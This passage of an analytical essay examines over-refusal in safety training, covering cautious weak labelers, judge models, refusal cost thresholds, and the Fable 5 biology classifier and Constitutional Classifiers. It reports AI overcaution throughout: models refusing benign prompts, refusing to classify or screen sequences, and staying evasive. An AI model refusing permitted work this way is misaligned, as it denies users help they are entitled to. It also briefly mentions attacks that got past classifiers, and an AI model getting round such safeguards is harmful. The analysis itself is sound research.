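If a developer asks a model whether a prompt is "harmful", the answer depends on how the model interprets that word. The developer can instead supply a policy and ask narrower questions, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did at OpenAI for chatbot replies in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their grader model estimates the probability that statements such as "the response contains a short apology" are true. A weighted sum of these estimates forms part of the reward, with different weights for requests that the chatbot should refuse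 and those it should answer.

The resulting chatbot scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings, which refused more safe prompts. The grader had to be large, since its average accuracy on hand-labeled statements was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% across four sizes, from smallest to largest. However, the rules apply to a reply only after something else has classified the prompt. If a moderation model wrongly puts a harmless prompt in a forbidden category, the rules will reward a well-worded refusal.

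Lyu and Rahmani's fixed questions cover the prompt as well. In an earlier version of their method, the model described each prompt while also reading a reply. For 291 of 481 pairs, its description of the same prompt changed with the reply. Students trained on labels from prompt-only descriptions had a refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard benign prompts 3.0 percentage points lower than students trained on the earlier labels. A model judging the labeler's flags should therefore probably read only the prompt, not the refusal that the flag produced.

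Written questions make the judge's bias easier to find, though they don't remove it. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers with the majority view of six human raters on 200 prompts. On whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, 43 of the model's answers were a wrong "yes" and none were a wrong "no". Under their rules, a "yes" on a sensitive topic means that a helpful reply counts as harmful compliance, so these errors favor refusal. A developer who sees this pattern can reword that question instead of distrusting every label.

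### The circularity objection

Filtering can look circular because it uses the strong model's judgment of harm to override the weak labels, when the developer relies on those labels because nobody has verified that judgment. A developer who knew the judgment was better could use it directly and skip the labeler. Otherwise, filtering may only replace one set of errors with another. The judgment comes from pretraining and, in a finished chatbot, from earlier safety training whose labels may have had the same bias as the weak labels.

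There is some evidence that model judges err toward caution, as cautious labelers do. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked a language model's safety verdicts on 500 replies and found that it had called 43 safe replies unsafe and only 3 unsafe replies safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material, such as prevention advice. The topic had apparently triggered the unsafe verdicts.

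Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models for a related weakness. They asked each to compare a reply with an identical copy that began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy as safer by a margin of 97 percentage points, though two of the judges didn't favor apologies. Larger models weren't consistently less susceptible. A judge like GPT-4 Turbo might therefore prefer a stock refusal to a helpful answer because the refusal includes an apology.

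A developer can't tell from the number of disputes whether a judge is biased. Suppose both judges in the running example also dispute the 70 false flags on everyday prompts. The good judge then disputes 27% of all flags, and the biased one disputes 12%. A developer who sees 12% could reasonably conclude that the labeler was fairly accurate. Mixing the model's judgment with the weak labels generally can't remove the errors either if both are biased, as *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* points out.

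### Checking the judge

The objection has less force for over-refusal than for weak-to-strong training in general. Almost any programmer can confirm that killing a Python process is harmless, whereas people may be unable to check a superhuman model's most difficult work. A developer can therefore test the judge on gold data drawn from the same kinds of prompts. With 100 wrongly flagged borderline prompts, the margin of error is about 6 points for a measured dispute rate of 90% and about 9 points for a rate of 30%. This is easily precise enough to tell the two judges apart, but not to settle whether the second falls short of the 33% needed for dropping to work.

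Another option is to use a version of the model from before its refusal training. Mu and colleagues chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it was more precise at labeling forbidden content. Using an earlier version avoids bias from earlier safety labels but not from chatbot refusals in the pretraining data.

People can also review the disputed flags. In the running example, they would read the 664 flags that the good judge disputes instead of all 2,470. They should also read a random sample of the flags that the judge accepts, since they would otherwise never see the false flags that a biased judge accepts. Among 100 accepted flags, they would find about 3 false ones with the good judge and 19 with the biased one. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a related system that accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough and otherwise consults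 a stronger model. The system guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. As with gold data, those people must not be over-cautious themselves.

A second judge helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used agreement between two models to find mislabeled test questions, and the corrections were more precise when the models were more confident. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better agreement with people by combining several judges, but apologetic wording still influenced their best panels. Models trained on similar refusals may well wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

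### Correct flags that the judge disputes

Filtering can also remove correct flags. A judge that disputes 3% of them, or 54 flags, is safe if those flags are scattered over all the harmful prompts, but not if they are concentrated in one subject. Suppose 60 of the harmful prompts are requests for help with pension fraud, and the labeler flagged 54 of them. If the judge classifies all 54 as ordinary financial questions, the filter removes every refusal on the subject. The student's only remaining examples of pension fraud requests are the six that the labeler missed, all paired with answers.

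This could plausibly happen in finance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence. A weak labeler that crudely flags every mention of pensions may label the fraud requests correctly, and a more sophisticated judge may then reject those correct labels.

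Filtering can lose flagged prompts even if the judge never misclassifies one, because it may fail to classify some at all. In Lyu and Rahmani's test, the model answered 8 of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm with a refusal or a message of support instead of the requested classification. It classified all the other prompts in the set of 200, including 19 harmless ones about self-harm that chatbots tend to refuse. A pipeline that drops unclassified prompts would lose more than a third of its harmful self-harm examples and none of the harmless ones.

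A developer can limit this damage by counting disputes separately for each kind of harm and having people review any category in which the judge disputes an unusually large share of the flags. In the pension example, the judge disputes 3% of correct flags overall but 100% of the correct fraud flags. Where a missed harm would be especially serious, the developer can keep disputed flags at half weight until someone has read them.

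## Whether caution is an acceptable default for more capable models

Finding false flags takes work, and removing them can let harmful requests through. A developer might therefore leave them in and accept a strong model that refuses too much. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. A missed harm costs more than a false refusal.
2. The gap between the two costs widens as models become more capable.
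3. People notice false refusals and developers can repair them later, whereas some harms are permanent.
4. Training on cautious labels does reduce missed harms.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on the first three when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false refusals and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A separate classifier did most of the blocking, so this decision didn't depend on what a student learns from cautious labels.

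### When to refuse

Let F be the cost of a false refusal, M the cost of a missed harm and p the probability that a prompt is harmful. Refusing is a mistake only if the prompt is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Answering is a mistake only if the prompt is harmful, so its expected cost is pM. Refusing is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a missed harm, relative to a false refusal | Refuse when the probability of harm exceeds |
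|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If answering a harmful prompt is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing a group of prompts can be worthwhile even if about 95% of them are harmless. This weighting allows a lot of over-refusal, but only where there is real doubt about whether the prompts are harmful. It doesn't justify refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, because almost nobody who asks means any harm.

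By this measure, the over-cautious student in the running example does better than its labeler. The labeler's 200 missed harms count for 4,000 and its 670 false flags count for 670, for a total of 4,670. The student, which learns the majority label, refuses all 1,000 borderline benign prompts but misses no harmful ones, for a total of 1,000.

However, the rule applies to the probability of harm, while a student trained on weak labels estimates the probability that the labeler would flag a prompt. A developer who applies a cautious cut-off directly to scores learned from cautious labels therefore counts the caution twice. For example, if the labeler's 670 false flags were random, the student would score every benign prompt at about 8% and would refuse them all at a cut-off of 4.8%. Under the formula for class-conditional noise, the correct cut-off for these scores is 0.084 + 0.816 × 0.048,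 or about 12%.

### How capability changes the costs

A weak model adds little danger if it only repeats what a user could easily find elsewhere. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give capabilities unavailable elsewhere to someone developing a biological weapon. For requests of this kind, failing to refuse does more harm as models become more capable.

But the value of help also rises with capability. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good. If greater capability makes wrongly helping and wrongly refusing both ten times worse, the cut-off for refusal should stay the same. More caution is justified only if harm grows faster than the value of help, which is plausible for weapons but much less so for insults or explicit fiction. A single cautious default for every subject is therefore hard to justify on these grounds.

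Medicine also shows why the two are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. If wrongly blocking a research question is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking an ordinary one, and a missed harm is still 20 times as bad, the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 33%. Anthropic's position implies that missed harms in virology are far worse than that, and its classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

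Fable 5 normally passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. If that model's answer is worth 80% as much to a legitimate user and poses no serious risk, the user loses only a fifth as much from a false refusal. At the original ratio of 20 to 1, this lowers the cut-off for refusing to about 1%, so a good fallback makes more caution reasonable.

Refusing can also be the dangerous choice. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. The much smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none. If a laboratory relied on one of the larger models and let through the sequences it refused to assess, dangerous ones would be missed. Cyber defenders face a similar problem, since the models Campbell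 and colleagues tested refused many requests to secure a system's weak points.

### Whether developers notice and repair false refusals

Fable 5 is some evidence for this premise. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's over-blocking became a running joke. Anthropic could also count how often the classifier fired. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, then retrained it. The update, announced two months after launch, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

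Caution that a model learns in training is harder to trace because no separate classifier records each refusal, and an evasive answer may not look like a refusal. The 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes an earlier chatbot that often evaded controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. The researchers blamed the crowdworkers who compared the chatbot's replies and rewarded evasive ones to harmful prompts. This is a case of raters' caution passing to a chatbot, although the raters weren't less capable than the model.

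The researchers repaired it, but they needed a new training method. They had a model criticize and revise its own replies according to written principles, then trained it further on AI-generated preferences. The resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. Later repairs have sometimes had side effects. When Xue and colleagues reduced false refusals by adding matched benign examples, their model also complied with more harmful requests.

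Developers never learn about some false refusals. A patient who gets no answer about a medication may stop asking, and the developer then has no complaint to investigate. Delay in correcting false refusals can also do harm, because chatbot refusals can end up in the pretraining data of later models.

### Whether cautious labels prevent harm

The remaining premise matters most for weak labels. Without a direct test, the evidence comes mostly from classifiers, and it is mixed.

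A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts. In the comparison by Tasawong and colleagues, the defensive version of the Aegis guard missed half as many harmful prompts as the permissive one. From their averages, I estimate about 2.3 additional false flags for each additional harmful prompt caught, which is a good trade if missing a harmful prompt is 20 times as bad as a false flag.

That trade-off depends on how common harmful prompts are. If the ratio of benign to harmful prompts were 1,000 times higher than in the test suites, the same change would produce about 2,300 false flags for each additional harmful prompt caught. The real figure would probably be lower because everyday prompts rarely look dangerous, but a setting that works well on a test suite may still be far too cautious for ordinary traffic.

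Other kinds of caution have little or no safety benefit. In Hu's comparison of labelers, Llama-3.1-8B flagged about three times as many benign items as Gemma-2-9B but missed almost the same share of harmful ones. Similarly, Lyu and Rahmani's rule-based labels reduced refusals of benign prompts but barely changed refusals of harmful ones.

Extra caution in the labels can also add false refusals without preventing any harm when the student learns the majority label. In the running example, raising the labeler's flag rate on borderline benign prompts from 40% to 60% adds 1,000 false refusals and prevents no harm. Caution would help a student that couldn't distinguish borderline benign prompts from harmful ones, because two thirds of the combined group are harmful.

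Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide the longest record of a developer adjusting this balance. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes their successor.

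| System | Effect on Claude traffic | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Refused about 44% | No reported attack succeeded on all ten test questions |
| Improved method, same rules | Refused about 1.74% | Fewer successful attacks than the prototype in automated tests |
| Improved method, chemical weapons rules | Added 0.38 percentage points to refusals | Blocked over 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers |
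| 2026 system | Flagged 0.05% | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

The prototype's designers prioritized robustness, and Sharma and colleagues call its refusal rate impractically high. To reduce it, they greatly expanded the rules describing harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and added more varied training data. The improved version refused about one twenty-fifth as much traffic, yet it let fewer attacks through in automated tests. Most of the prototype's extra caution therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

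The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic's staff ran the tests, and the human attackers had targeted only the prototype. The chemical weapons version also used different rules from the rows above it. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that it wasn't statistically significant.

The 2026 figure comes from running the system on real traffic without blocking anything, and it includes every flag, even correct ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as a refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% below the earlier version's. The improvement in protection is easier to compare because people attacked both versions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the earlier version, nearly four times the rate for the new one.

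### Who bears the cost

The average refusal rate can be low even when one group of users gets almost no help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions on average. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test with no named author, gave the model 15 multiple-choice exam questions from each of eight subjects and found very different rates in some of them.

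| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so they were within what Anthropic permits its models to answer. The classifier was tested at only one point in time, and with 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. But the blocked questions were clearly concentrated in biology, chemistry and medicine, which fits Anthropic's own account of the launch.

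The test also recorded error messages instead of answers from a fallback model. It ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, where one such error could stop a longer automated task. For these users, a false refusal did more harm than getting the fallback model's answer would have.

The cost rule adds up errors regardless of whom they affect. It treats 500 false refusals spread over 10,000 users the same as 500 that all fall on 20 biology teachers. The 10,000 users would hardly notice, while the teachers might have to stop using the product. The same concern applies to identity terms, since the June 2026 audit found that guards flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people.

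Separate access for trusted users can reduce over-refusal. Anthropic offers some cyber defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and runs a verification program for life scientists. Verification supplies context that a classifier lacks, so a given question from a verified user is less likely to lead to harm. Such programs do little for a high-school student who asks about giraffes. A developer could protect such users by setting a maximum false-refusal rate for each subject and each group of users.

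### Users who go elsewhere

Another objection is that users who are refused help will move to a less careful system. That system may also give attackers the help that the cautious model refused, in which case the refusal prevents less harm than it appears to.

The availability of equally good answers elsewhere justifies a looser cut-off only if attackers find them more often than legitimate users do. If half of each group finds one, a refusal prevents half as much harm and destroys half as much value, so the ratio between them stays at 20 to 1. If 80% of attackers but only 50% of legitimate users find one, the ratio falls to 8 to 1 and the cut-off rises to 11%.

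The objection is therefore strongest for help that many systems offer. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the company found that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic believes that Fable 5's most dangerous capabilities have no substitute, so refusing could still prevent considerable harm.

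A refusal can also drive away someone who would otherwise have used the careful system for years, including for questions where its safeguards would have been useful. Counting only the harm from the one unanswered question leaves out this loss.

### Replies between refusing and answering

The rule so far allows only a full answer or a refusal, but a chatbot can also give a partial answer. OpenAI's safe completions do this, for instance by explaining a general principle without operational details.

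Suppose that a partial answer loses 30% of the value for a legitimate user and gives an attacker 10% of the dangerous help. With F = 1 and M = 20, its expected cost is:

0.3(1 − p) + 2p

A partial answer has a lower expected loss than a full answer when p is above 1.6%, and a lower expected loss than a refusal when p is below 26%. If the chatbot can only answer in full or refuse, it refuses every prompt with p above 4.8%. If it can also answer partially, it refuses only above 26%, but it withholds some details when p is between 1.6% and 4.8%, where it would otherwise have answered in full.

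OpenAI reported that safe-completion training made its models more helpful and their remaining safety failures less severe. But a labeler that reacts to keywords could flag the word "kill" in a reply as easily as in a prompt, and the chatbot might then learn to be vague instead of refusing. The chatbot would look better on a simple count of refusals without being much more useful.

### Accurate labels with an adjustable threshold

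A developer who wants caution can train a classifier on the most accurate labels available, instead of cautious ones, and then choose how high the estimated probability of harm must be before the classifier blocks a request. The threshold could be 1% for questions about pathogens and 50% for questions about insults.

A classifier threshold places the extra refusals on the prompts most likely to be harmful, provided the classifier ranks them well, while cautious labels may place them on whatever prompts the labeler misunderstood. A threshold is also quicker to change, because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

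The developer doesn't need to decide how much each error matters. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed the false-positive rate to rise by 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns and to total 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, they allowed it to rise by 5 points. However, these limits applied to whole datasets, and false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

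Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks prompts wrongly. If Fable 5's original classifier scored a question about giraffes as high as one about dangerous viruses, no threshold would have blocked only the second. Anthropic had to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier to tell them apart. The developer therefore still needs accurate labels, and has to get them with the gold data and review methods that a cautious default was supposed to avoid.

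An over-cautious classifier can still be useful if its flags lead to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that needs little computation to screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier, whose threshold they had set to flag only 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. A false flag from the first classifier then uses some extra computation but does not by itself block an answer. Anthropic estimates that its final two-stage system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

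The same arrangement could work for training data. A cautious weak labeler would select prompts for review, and a better judge would decide which ones the student should learn to refuse.

### Pressure on the threshold

A defender of cautious labels can reply that an adjustable threshold is too easy to loosen. A company losing customers could raise it overnight, whereas removing caution from a trained model takes more effort. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom", but argues that companies can also push one another toward better practices by setting an example.

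Commercial pressure can increase over-refusal too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This gave most users the model sooner but made it less useful to those who wanted help with biology. At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as stricter than ideal.

Governments can also push developers toward caution. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of the Amazon report, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, even though the technique had exposed no uniquely dangerous capability.

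In November, Anthropic instead paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A pause withholds the new model from everyone, including legitimate users, but it doesn't single out biologists or train a student model to refuse harmless questions.

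The decision to pause the release doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors at first. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. That is weak evidence about longer delays, which could drive customers away.

Outside scrutiny could make it harder to loosen a threshold quietly. Anthropic has already given several outside evaluators employee-like access to its models. They could run the same harmful and borderline benign prompts before and after each change and publish both error rates. Testing would also reveal changes in a model trained on cautious labels, but the cause would be harder to trace because the caution would be spread across thousands of training examples instead of recorded as a number.
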